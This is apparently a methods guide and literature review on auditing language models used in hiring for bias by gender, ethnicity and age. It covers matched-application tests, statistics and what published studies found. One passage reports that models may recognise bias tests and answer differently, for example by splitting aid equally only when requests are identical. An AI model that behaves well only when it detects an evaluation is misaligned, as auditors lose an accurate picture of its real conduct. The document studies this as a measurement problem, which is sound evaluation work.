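Not all 300 discordant pairs are cases of discrimination. If rescoring unchanged applications flips the decision in, say, 240 of 5,000 cases, most of the discordant pairs are probably random. Random flips should favor each version of the application equally often, so they make a real effect harder to detect but don't create a false one on average.

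For numerical scores, the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's in each pair and tests whether the average difference is zero. The share of pairs in which only one version meets the cut-off is still worth reporting, because a score difference matters to candidates only if it changes a decision or a ranking.

### How many pairs a test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The number of pairs needed depends on the gap to be detected, *d*, and the share of pairs that are discordant, *q*. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, it is

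*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *d*²))² / *d*²

If the gap is 1 percentage point and 6% of pairs are discordant, *d* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.06. The term in brackets is 0.480 + 0.206 = 0.686, and 0.686² / 0.0001 gives about 4,700 pairs.

| Discordant pairs | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,300 | 1,600 | 390 |
| 6% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| 15% | 47,100 | 11,800 | 2,900 |

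Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The share of discordant pairs is hard to guess in advance, since it ranged from about 2% to 15% across Gao and colleagues' fourteen models. A pilot with a few hundred pairs is therefore worth running first. Pairing still takes far fewer applications than comparing two unmatched groups, which would need about 39,000 applications each to detect a 1-point gap when pass rates are near 50%.

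### Clustering and multiple tests

The formula assumes that every pair is independent, but pairs made from the same base application or job post tend to respond alike. A rough correction divides the number of pairs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of pairs that share a base application, and *r* is the correlation between their within-pair differences. Suppose the 5,000 pairs came from 1,250 base applications, four pairs each, with *r* = 0.1. The design effect would be 1.3, so the test would provide as much evidence as about 3,800 independent pairs, and the 1.2-point gap would remain significant. If the pairs came from only 12 base applications, even *r* = 0.02 would give a design effect of 9.3. The test would then be equivalent to about 540 independent pairs, and the gap would no longer be significant. Thousands of versions generated from a handful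 of résumés therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

Gao and colleagues, who made four pairs for each post, handle this with a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole posts at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original sample, and then recalculate the gap. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Keita and colleagues instead average the differences for each base candidate and then test the averages.

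Applications that carry the same name form a cluster too, because they share any effect specific to that name. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore include separate terms for the base application and the name in their statistical model. They also repeat the analysis leaving out each name and each base application in turn, which would show whether a result depends on just one of them.

A test with many groups also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Keita and colleagues' design has twelve versions of each résumé, which allows 66 pairwise comparisons. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, giving 0.00076. The worked example's probability of 0.00066 would be just below that. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, and Vohra and Ravikiran apply it to 36 planned comparisons. They also chose one main comparison before collecting any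 data, so they could not later present the most striking result as the main one.

### What the test establishes

A well-run matched test shows that changing the cue changed this system's decisions for these jobs and applications. Describing the result as an effect of ethnicity or age assumes that nothing else the cue suggests influenced those decisions. The employer has to repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or cut-off changes.

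In the worked example the impact ratio is 54.0 / 55.2 = 0.98, far above four-fifths, yet the scorer treats otherwise identical candidates differently.

A matched test can also miss a difference in pass rates between groups. Suppose a scorer rejects everyone with a career gap and passes everyone else, and 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap. Both versions of every matched application have the same work history, so the test finds no discordant pairs. Among real applicants, 70% of women and 90% of men would pass, an impact ratio of 0.78.

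Gaebler and colleagues make a similar point about a model that deletes names and pronouns before it scores. A test that swaps names would correctly find no effect, but the model could still penalise applicants whose group it inferred from the rest of the application. A matched test holds constant everything except the chosen cue, so it cannot detect disparities that arise from real differences between applicants, whether job-related or proxies for group membership. An auditor needs real outcome data to find those disparities.

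## How a matched test can give the wrong verdict

A matched application test can show bias where there is none, or miss bias that exists, even when the applications differ only in a name. The way the question is posed can cause either error. Two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on how much this matters.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for charitable aid, such as help with rent, under names that signalled ethnicity and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black-named claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white-named ones, and Hispanic and Asian names also had a small advantage. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian-named claimants placed 0.067 positions below white-named ones, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings, while Black-named claimants did neither better nor worse than white-named ones. Lukk concludes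 that the format of a test can reverse the direction of the bias it finds, which would explain why earlier tests contradict each other.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and had five recent models rate the profiles, accept or reject them, and rank them in sets of four. The study took 40,726 requests, including follow-ups. The 36 planned comparisons covered three ethnic groups and women in each field and format, and none was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

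The studies used different models and materials, and Lukk required a strict ranking while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the aid requests on their own five models, both effects pointed the same way as before, but the margins of error were too wide to confirm either. The two studies may not conflict on ratings. Black names gained 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half the advantage in the aid study, and each result would have been significant on its own. A small advantage in ratings therefore remains plausible, while the evidence for a penalty in rankings is weaker.

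### Order and labels

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.18. Measured in standard deviations, this gain was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, but the data are not enough to establish which is really larger.

Order can matter much more in a choice between two candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between pairs of CVs and picked the first one 63.5% of the time. If a tester always listed the man first, a model with this position bias and no gender preference would appear to favour men by 27 percentage points. However, one of the 22 models favoured the second CV, and the models that Roy and colleagues tested were most likely to pick the strongest of four candidates when it came last. Because the direction varies,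 an auditor can't subtract a standard correction and has to submit every pair in both orders.

Labels that replace names also need to be balanced between men and women. Rozado replaced men's names with "Candidate A" and women's with "Candidate B", and the models picked A 52.3% of the time. This looked like a slight preference for men, although the CVs no longer indicated anyone's gender. The apparent preference disappeared when each label stood for men and women equally often.

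Swapping the order of the two candidates cancels the average effect of position, but if the model mostly chooses by position, the test can detect little else. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that, in a test outside hiring, four models forced to choose between two texts picked the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs. In a hiring test, each candidate in such a pair would win once, whatever their names. An auditor should report the share of these pairs, because a high share means the test could miss a bias.

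### Formats that hide or create a gap

For each of 14 jobs, Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé or added three preferred ones. The table shows the share of jobs in which the model's average answer moved in the right direction.

| | Removed, pass/fail | Removed, score 0–100 | Added, pass/fail | Added, score 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 93% | 14% | 100% |
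| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The original résumés already met every requirement. If a model shortlists such a résumé every time, neither an extra qualification nor a favoured name can raise its pass rate. *Beyond the Name* had this problem because most of its models shortlisted everybody, which left no differences to compare. A pass/fail test needs a pass rate well away from 0% and 100%, such as the 56% in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test.

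A model's comparisons can also contradict its scores. DeepSeek and Nemotron gave lower scores in every job when qualifications were missing, but they were the two models that usually failed to pick the stronger résumé when it came first. A finding about a model's scores may therefore not apply when an employer has the same model compare candidates.

Forcing a choice can also turn a negligible difference into a visible one. The models Rozado tested gave men and women almost the same ratings when they scored CVs separately, but picked the woman in 56.9% of forced choices. In *Beyond the Name*, forbidding ties produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 relative to an Anglo-Australian comparator, which would suggest severe discrimination, but when the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie at least 94% of the time.

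*Beyond the Name* calls the 0.39 spurious and attributes it to candidate order and a preference for more complete résumés. An employer can't dismiss such a ratio if its system has to name one winner, because the model's tie-breaking then decides who gets the interview, whatever the cause. If ties go to a recruiter, the ratio is weak evidence of the outcome. The test should therefore use the employer's own format, including its rule for ties.

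### Tests that a model recognises

Four applications that are identical except for names from different ethnic groups make the purpose of the test obvious. Lukk had models divide $10,000 between claimants whose requests differed only in the name, and the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the sets that varied ethnicity and 28% of those that varied gender.

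Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect a test and behave well, they may have learned to respond this way to prompts that resemble known bias tests, or they may be right to treat identical needs equally. Lukk also argues that the behaviour is specific to protected attributes, because the models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of the need differed. But the cause of someone's need, such as losing a job or quitting one, could reasonably affect who gets help, so changing it is a poor comparison for changing a name.

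Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, which was sets of applications that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models declared a tie in all of these sets, as they did in all the sets that differed only in ethnicity. This is consistent with the models simply tying applications that have no relevant difference. But it doesn't rule out that they tied them because they recognised a bias test. When asked in a new session what the request had been for, the models described 89% of both kinds of set as a fairness or bias test.

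The way a tester asks models whether they recognize a bias test also affects the result. Some sets mixed different profiles but had no demographic contrast. When the models could pick "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of answers, they picked it for 74% of these sets. When they answered in their own words, they gave that description for only 5%, so most of the apparent recognition in these sets came from the question.

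Either way, a side-by-side test of identical applications ends in ties and cannot measure a preference. One remedy is to score each version alone. Another is to vary the profiles within each set while balancing the groups across sets, as in this simplified design:

| | Strongest profile | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| Set 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
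| Set 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| Set 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

No single set looks like a test, but each group appears with every profile once across the sets, so the groups' average ranks are comparable. The auditor also balances the order within the sets.

Lukk found that disguising the test in this way raised the average gap between ethnic groups from $36 to $121. Some of the increase may be noise. The figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation tends to raise them. Amounts also vary more when the requests differ. A placebo test, in which the auditor divides names from a single group into made-up groups, would show how much of the gap is noise. Any gap between the made-up groups must be due to chance or a flaw in the design.

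### Groups with different applications

A matched test can be unbalanced without anyone noticing. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of their hiring test with reworded instructions. The original test had found almost no difference between Black-named and white-named candidates, but with one new wording, Black-named candidates averaged 3.01 and white-named candidates 3.43. The wording seemed to have created a large bias.

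In fact, the two groups had received different applications. Under the original instructions, the applications later given Black names had averaged 2.96 and those later given white names 3.39, so the new wording had raised both by about the same amount. When Vohra and Ravikiran reassigned the names so that each application carried equal numbers of Black and white names, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

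The mistake came from the rule that assigned names to applications. Suppose a program goes through 12 applications in order while cycling through four names, one per group. Applications 1, 5 and 9 get the first name. On the next pass, application 1 gets the first name again, because 12 is a multiple of 4. Each application therefore carries only one group's name, however long the program runs. An auditor can catch this by scoring the applications without names, then comparing the average scores of the applications assigned to each group. In a balanced test, these averages are identical.

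Differences in the text can mislead in the same way. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, found a preference for candidates who appeared more experienced, which could have been mistaken for age bias. Most of the preference came from how the résumés had been constructed.

Keita and colleagues measured how much wording contributed to the gender gap in salaries estimated by language models. With a prompt describing an ordinary recruiter, the name, title and pronouns accounted for 59% of the gap in DeepSeek, 36% in Llama and 32% in Mistral. The rest came from differences in the words used to describe men and women. In GPT-4o-mini, these differences could account for the whole gap. If the question is how a model treats a man and a woman with the same text, it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to gender.

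### Random changes and striking pairs

Some audits report only a flip rate, which is the share of discordant pairs. Part of it is random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, reran identical cases on six models making simulated clinical decisions, and between 2.5% and 23.7% of repeat pairs disagreed. They also derived what a real effect adds:

expected flip rate = average disagreement between reruns + (difference in pass probability)²

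Suppose a borderline candidate passes 50% of the time under one name and 60% under another. Two runs under the first name disagree 50% of the time and two under the second disagree 48% of the time, an average of 49%. The expected flip rate, which is how often the result differs between the two names, is 49% + 0.1² = 50%. A serious bias of 10 percentage points has therefore raised the flip rate only one point above the average rerun rate. This makes the flip rate weak evidence of bias when it is high and of fairness when it matches the rerun rate. The auditor needs to know the direction of each change, which McNemar's test uses.

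Individual examples are even less reliable. Roy and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B gave a software résumé 55 with a surname associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and 78 with another surname. On a legal résumé, Nemotron's scores differed by the same 23 points in the opposite direction. Across all names, scores did not differ significantly between the surname groups. With 80 named versions of each résumé, a tester can choose from 3,160 pairs, and the scores within some pairs will differ a lot by chance.

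### When to believe a null result

A test that finds no significant gap may be too weak to detect one. Two checks help tell a weak test from real evidence that any gap is small.

The first is a planted disparity. The auditor randomly swaps the group labels within each pair of recorded answers to remove any real gap, then changes enough of one group's passes to failures to create a gap of known size. Repeating this many times shows how often the test detects a gap of that size.

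Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by adding gaps of known size to their triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, but for gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 the margins of error included zero. The effects in dispute are about as small as these last two, so the check does little to support the null result.

Changing recorded answers tests only the statistics. To test the rest of the audit, the auditor can plant the bias in a model. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained a toxic-comment classifier on labels deliberately corrupted more for one group, so that the audit had a known gap in accuracy to find. *Minimal But Conditional* more simply confirmed that its models responded to real differences in candidate quality. This check rules out a model that ignores the résumé, but the test could still be too weak to find a small effect of a name.

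The second check is an equivalence test. The auditor decides beforehand how large a gap would matter and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit on both sides of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran set their limits at the effects from the aid study. These are their results for Black compared with white names in hiring:

| | Estimate | 90% interval | Limit | Within the limit? |
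|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, points | +0.047 | +0.01 to +0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, positions, first 150 sets | +0.03 | −0.12 to +0.17 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, positions, all 750 sets | +0.008 | −0.04 to +0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |

Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they added 600 sets after seeing the first ranking result. The larger sample is good evidence that Black names receive no ranking penalty as large as 0.067 positions in this test. But that limit comes from the penalty for Asian claimants, and the table contains no bound for Asian candidates. The rating result rules out very little, since an advantage of 0.084 points would be almost as large as the published one. The rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. Vohra and Ravikiran also didn't check whether the models associated the names with the intended groups, so weak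 cues may have hidden an effect.

A null result also applies only to the prompts tested. *Minimal But Conditional* tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and language about cultural fit, and the effects of race and gender stayed very small. Keita and colleagues report that other gaps have appeared only after researchers added realistic company context.

### Judging someone else's matched test

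1. Compare the model, prompt, jobs and answer format with those of the system in use. Find out what happens to ties.
2. Read two versions of the same application side by side. Note everything that differs besides the intended cue, and look for evidence that the model can identify the group from it.
3. Check that every group received the same applications, including in subsamples and follow-up tests. If the report doesn't say, ask for each group's average score without names.
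4. If the model compared candidates, check that each group appeared equally often in every position and under every label.
5. Look up the pass rate and the share of ties. If nearly everyone passed, failed or tied, the test cannot support a verdict.
6. Find the gap with its direction and confidence interval. Don't accept a flip rate, an average of absolute gaps or a few striking examples instead.
7. Count the names and base applications, not just the requests.
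8. Find out which comparison the testers chose as the main one before collecting data, and how many others they made.
9. If the test found no bias, decide what size of gap would matter to candidates. Check that the confidence interval excludes it and that the testers recovered a planted gap of that size.

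## What tests of language models have found on gender and ethnicity

Most matched tests published since 2024 have found that language models score women slightly higher than men with the same qualifications, though salary estimates often favour men. Results on ethnicity are less consistent. Different tests of the same model can give opposite results.

### Embedding rankers

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is an early study of embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The study put different first names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions and selected the most similar 10% for each job. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a significant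 advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's names in 11.1%.

The 85.1% is a share of tests, not of candidates, and a tiny but statistically significant gap counts as much as a large one. It is also unclear which tests the race figures count, because 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, which is not a whole number of tests.

The result on race depended on how common the names were. The white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, roughly in line with the sizes of the two US populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect how often a name appeared in the models' training text rather than a preference for white candidates, though this would still harm applicants with rare names.

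### Ratings by chat models

Gaebler and colleagues had eight chat models rate teaching applications from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, or replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports similar results from a later version of the study with 11 models, in which many of the differences were a few percentage points.

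An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They drew each candidate's work history, education and skills at random, so the gender and racial groups were equally qualified on average.

| Candidate | Score compared with a white man |
|---|---|
| Black woman | +0.38 |
| White woman | +0.22 |
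| Black man | −0.30 |

The gap between Black and white candidates overall is only −0.07, because the penalty for Black men and the bonus for Black women nearly cancel out.

The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added four newer models. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), a summary by the researchers, reports that all five models scored women higher. It is inconsistent about Black men, stating first that most of the models scored them lower and then that all five did.

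### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues compared the largest number of model generations. Fourteen models each answered yes or no for 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in a Black or white name, and thirteen of them did the same for 48,048 pairs of men and women. These six models show the range of results:

| Model | Year | Share of "yes" in the race test | Race gap, percentage points | Gender gap, percentage points |
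|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

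Of the thirteen models released after 2023, nine favoured Black names and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, and the other two had no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between model generations. There is strong evidence that later models rarely favour white or male candidates in this test, but the comparison includes only one earlier model, GPT-3.5. That model also accepted 91% of candidates, far more than most employers would interview.

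Gao and colleagues add that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women, which would suggest a common cause. In their published figures, the correlation between the two preferences is 0.31 across the thirteen models, but −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so the newer models do not support the claim.

GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt and the job postings were supposed to be the same. Names alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the two runs may have differed in some other way. The comparisons within each run may still be sound.

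### The same direction in Japanese

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage for women persists in a Japanese setting, where men hold most management positions. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave them 12 pairs of male and female first names, and prompted five models in Japanese to score them from 1 to 10.

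Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average, with a margin of error of 0.04. They also scored 0.14 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. GPT-4o had the largest gap relative to the variation in its answers, and Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gap.

The résumés still described American careers, so the study tested a change of language and format more than it tested Japanese careers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both converted the résumés and scored them. Neither fact should bias the comparison between men and women, since both had the same text. The main estimate uses 2,976 pairs, although the design would produce 7,200.

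### Salary estimates

Keita and colleagues asked language models for a salary instead of a score and found an advantage for men. Five models estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average salary was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

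Part of this gap came from the words used to describe men and women. When Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately, male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of four models and two roles. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight, by 1.2% to 2.0%, and three of those four involved the ordinary recruiter.

Race affected salaries less consistently. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups were significant with GPT-3.5 and none with Llama. Asian versions ranked highest on average, and white and Native American versions lowest. Models most often failed to identify these last two groups, so the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled any minority background.

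Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models from 2023 three separate questions about the same 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. The models generally rated women as more qualified than men and were 14% more likely to hire them, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women lower pay. The gap across all industries was under 3 cents on the dollar.

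### The studies side by side

| Study | Identity cue | Output | Models | Gender result | Ethnicity result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | First name | Top 10% by similarity | Three embedding models, 2023–24 | Men favoured more often | White names favoured, reversed with equally common names |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns | Rating, 1–5 | Eight, 2023–24 | Women higher | Minorities generally higher |
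| An and colleagues | Name | Score, 0–100 | GPT-3.5, then four from 2024 | Women higher | Black men lower, Black women higher with GPT-3.5 |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Name, or pronouns | Rating, hiring, pay | Seven, 2023 | Women higher, but usually paid less | Not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes/no | One from 2023, thirteen from 2024–26 | Men favoured by the 2023 model, women by most later ones | White names favoured by the 2023 model, Black names by most later ones |
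| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, wording, affiliations | Salary | GPT-3.5 and four others | Men higher | Varies by model |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Japanese first name | Score, 1–10 | Five, 2024–26 | Women higher | Not tested |

### Does post-training explain the differences?

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suspect that post-training intended to correct biases caused the advantage for women and minorities. The before-and-after comparisons by Wang, Shen and Thaler support this explanation.

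Tests of GPT-3.5 disagree about which gender it favours. It favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test but women in Gaebler and colleagues' and in An and colleagues'. It also scored men lower in every industry covered by *JobFair* (2024), according to Hoffstedde and colleagues' summary. Post-training does not explain the disagreement, because GPT-3.5 had already been through it. The results also don't fit the claim that older models favoured men and newer ones favour women, since GPT-3.5 is the older model that researchers have tested most.

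*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias and the other none. Differences between versions of GPT-3.5 might explain some of the disagreement among studies, but not the disagreement between these two.

Another possible reason is the pass rate. When a model accepts 91% of candidates, a gap can arise only from the 9% it rejects. An and colleagues' main example used a cut-off of 80 points, which about 35% of candidates reached. If GPT-3.5 favours men among weak candidates and women among strong ones, both results would be correct. Nobody has tested this, though it would only require scoring the same résumés in both formats.

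### Does the choice of output?

This explanation has better evidence. Gerszberg and colleagues used the same models and résumés for all three questions, and the advantage still moved from women to men when the question changed from hiring to pay.

DeepSeek's results also differ between studies. Versions of it favoured women in Gao and colleagues' yes/no test and in the Japanese scores, but gave men salaries 1.5% higher in Keita and colleagues' test with identical wording, at least when acting as an ordinary recruiter. GPT-4o-mini's results may not actually conflict. It favoured women in the yes/no test, and it no longer gave men higher salaries once the descriptive words were the same.

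A model may base a salary on what people like the candidate earn, and women earn less than men on average. Training against discrimination may have more effect on ratings, which are judgements of merit. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about a named person, for example in negotiations over a car. Black women's names led to the worst outcomes, whereas Black women had the highest scores in An and colleagues' résumé test.

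Rankings are harder to interpret. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) had models rank one man and one woman at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men an average rank of 1.11, so it put the man first in 89% of pairs, although it scored women higher in An and colleagues' study. The two résumés in each pair came from different people, so differences in quality could have contributed to this result. The GPT-4o results contain an error. The average ranks were 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women, but they must add up to 3 if every pair has a first and a second place.

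### Does the choice of cue?

Results depend on the cue used to signal gender or ethnicity. Wilson and Caliskan's result reversed when the names were equally common. In Gerszberg and colleagues' test, the pay gap for two models was about twice as large when pronouns signalled gender as when first names did. The gap that Keita and colleagues found came partly from wording. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a Singapore study, found effects from cues such as hobbies and languages without any names.

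Models can also prefer one name to another within the same group, which is one reason a test needs many names. *Fragile preferences* reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons.

The cue alone can't explain the direction of the gaps. Gao and colleagues used the same lists of names for all fourteen models and found gaps in both directions, so the models must differ too. Gerszberg and colleagues kept the cue the same, and the direction changed with the question. The direction probably depends on the combination of model, question and cue, which would mean that an employer can't infer it from a test of a different combination.

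### What a small gap does to a shortlist

Some published effect sizes make small gaps look very large. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports differences of more than two standard deviations, but explains that some models gave almost identical scores every time within a test condition. If one group's scores are nearly all 80 and another's are nearly all 82, the gap is large relative to the variation within each group but may be small relative to the differences between real candidates, which determine who makes a shortlist.

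Suppose 100 people apply from each of two equally qualified groups, and the employer interviews the ten with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve and identity shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, a gap measured at one pass rate can be converted to another:

new gap ≈ measured gap × (height of the curve at the new cut-off / height at the old cut-off)

In An and colleagues' test, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely than white men to reach the cut-off of 80. Multiplying this gap by the ratio of the standard bell curve's heights at pass rates of 5% and 35% (0.103 / 0.370) converts it to a gap of 0.4 points on the shortlist. White men would get about 5.2 of the ten places and Black men 4.8. The table shows other results converted by the same method. The conversion for the Japanese study uses an assumed standard deviation of about 1.5 points for candidates' scores.

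| Result | Measured gap | Places out of ten | Places lost over 100 shortlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, white names against Black names | 0.61 points at a 48% pass rate | 4.9 against 5.1 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, Black men against white men | 1.4 points at 35% | 4.8 against 5.2 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, white names against Black names | 3.01 points at 42% | 4.6 against 5.4 | 40 |
| Japanese study, men against women | 0.16 points on the 1–10 scale | 4.4 against 5.6 | 60 |
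| Claude 3 Haiku, men against women | 5.80 points at 25% | 4.1 against 5.9 | 95 |

The stricter cut-off also lowers the impact ratio. For Llama 3.1 8B, it falls from 0.93 at the tested pass rate to 0.85 on the shortlist. For Claude 3 Haiku, it falls from 0.79, already just below four-fifths, to about 0.7.

No employer could notice most of these effects from its own shortlists. On a shortlist of ten, chance typically moves a group's share by about one and a half places in either direction. Over 100 shortlists, it moves the total by about 15 places, nearly as much as the 20 lost in the GPT-3.5 example. If a vendor produced 10,000 shortlists with the same model, the disadvantaged group would lose about 2,000 places, and the gap would be clear in the vendor's records.

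These estimates come from short, standardised prompts, so the gap in an employer's own system may be smaller or larger. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in five recent models. However, Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once prompts included realistic context.

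## What tests of language models have found on age and nationality

Researchers have tested language models for bias by age and nationality far less often than for bias by gender and ethnicity. None of the seven studies compared in the previous section set out to test either. Gao and colleagues took their method from a field experiment that also varied age, but focused their audit on race.

One reason is that researchers can signal both gender and ethnicity with a single name from an existing list, while the usual cues for age and nationality also change a candidate's apparent experience or permission to work. Developers also have less legal pressure to test for bias by age or nationality, since New York's required audits cover neither.

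### Ten models and a graduation year

The most thorough test of age is *Monocultural Biases*, in which ten models chose which of two invented candidates to interview for a vacancy. The vacancies covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest someone Black or white, male or female, and aged 22 to 35 or 45 to 58, and kept the other candidate the same. Each model judged 760 pairs in all eight versions, 20 times per version, before and after post-training.

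Older candidates' win rate in these contests was 2.1 percentage points lower than younger candidates' before post-training and 5.7 points lower afterwards. The researchers report this 3.6-point increase in the gap as 3.6%. If candidates win about half their contests overall, as intended, a 5.7-point gap means younger candidates win roughly 53% and older ones 47%, an impact ratio of 0.89.

All ten post-trained models favoured younger candidates, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. Post-training shifted eight of them further against older candidates and shifted Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 slightly the other way. The age shifts were more consistent across models than those for race and gender, which came largely from one or two unusual models.

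The researchers could test the stages in between for only one model, Olmo 3. Its age gap rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers, and barely changed after that. The weight the model gave to relevant skills also increased most during this stage.

Each profile listed only a job title, a degree, a university, a graduation year and a few skills. Without dates of employment, the graduation year was the only clue to both age and experience. If the models inferred that older candidates had more experience, the true age penalty may be larger than 5.7 points. But the older and younger versions had the same job title, and a 55-year-old project engineer may look less successful than a 30-year-old one, which could explain part of the penalty. A test with full work histories could separate these effects. All ten models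 were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### The same people rejected everywhere

An applicant rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, but this helps less if the employers use the same model, or models that make similar choices. Researchers call this a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy.

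In this invented example, younger and older people apply to ten employers. Every employer interviews 50% of its younger applicants and 40% of its older ones.

| | Younger applicants rejected by all ten | Older applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten employers decide independently | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Five share one model's decisions, five decide independently | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| All ten share one model's decisions | 50% | 60% |

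The first row is 0.5¹⁰ and 0.6¹⁰. In the second row, the five employers that share a model count as one decision, which gives 0.5⁶ and 0.6⁶. In every row, all ten employers have the same bias and older applicants get four interviews on average, but the interviews are distributed differently among them. In the last row, 40% of older applicants get ten interviews each and the rest get none. Each employer's impact ratio is 0.80 throughout, so an employer that audits only its own decisions can't detect the difference.

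*Monocultural Biases* used a similar measure, counting a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate in fewer than half of the trials. Its figures therefore include some people whom one model would have selected for an interview.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
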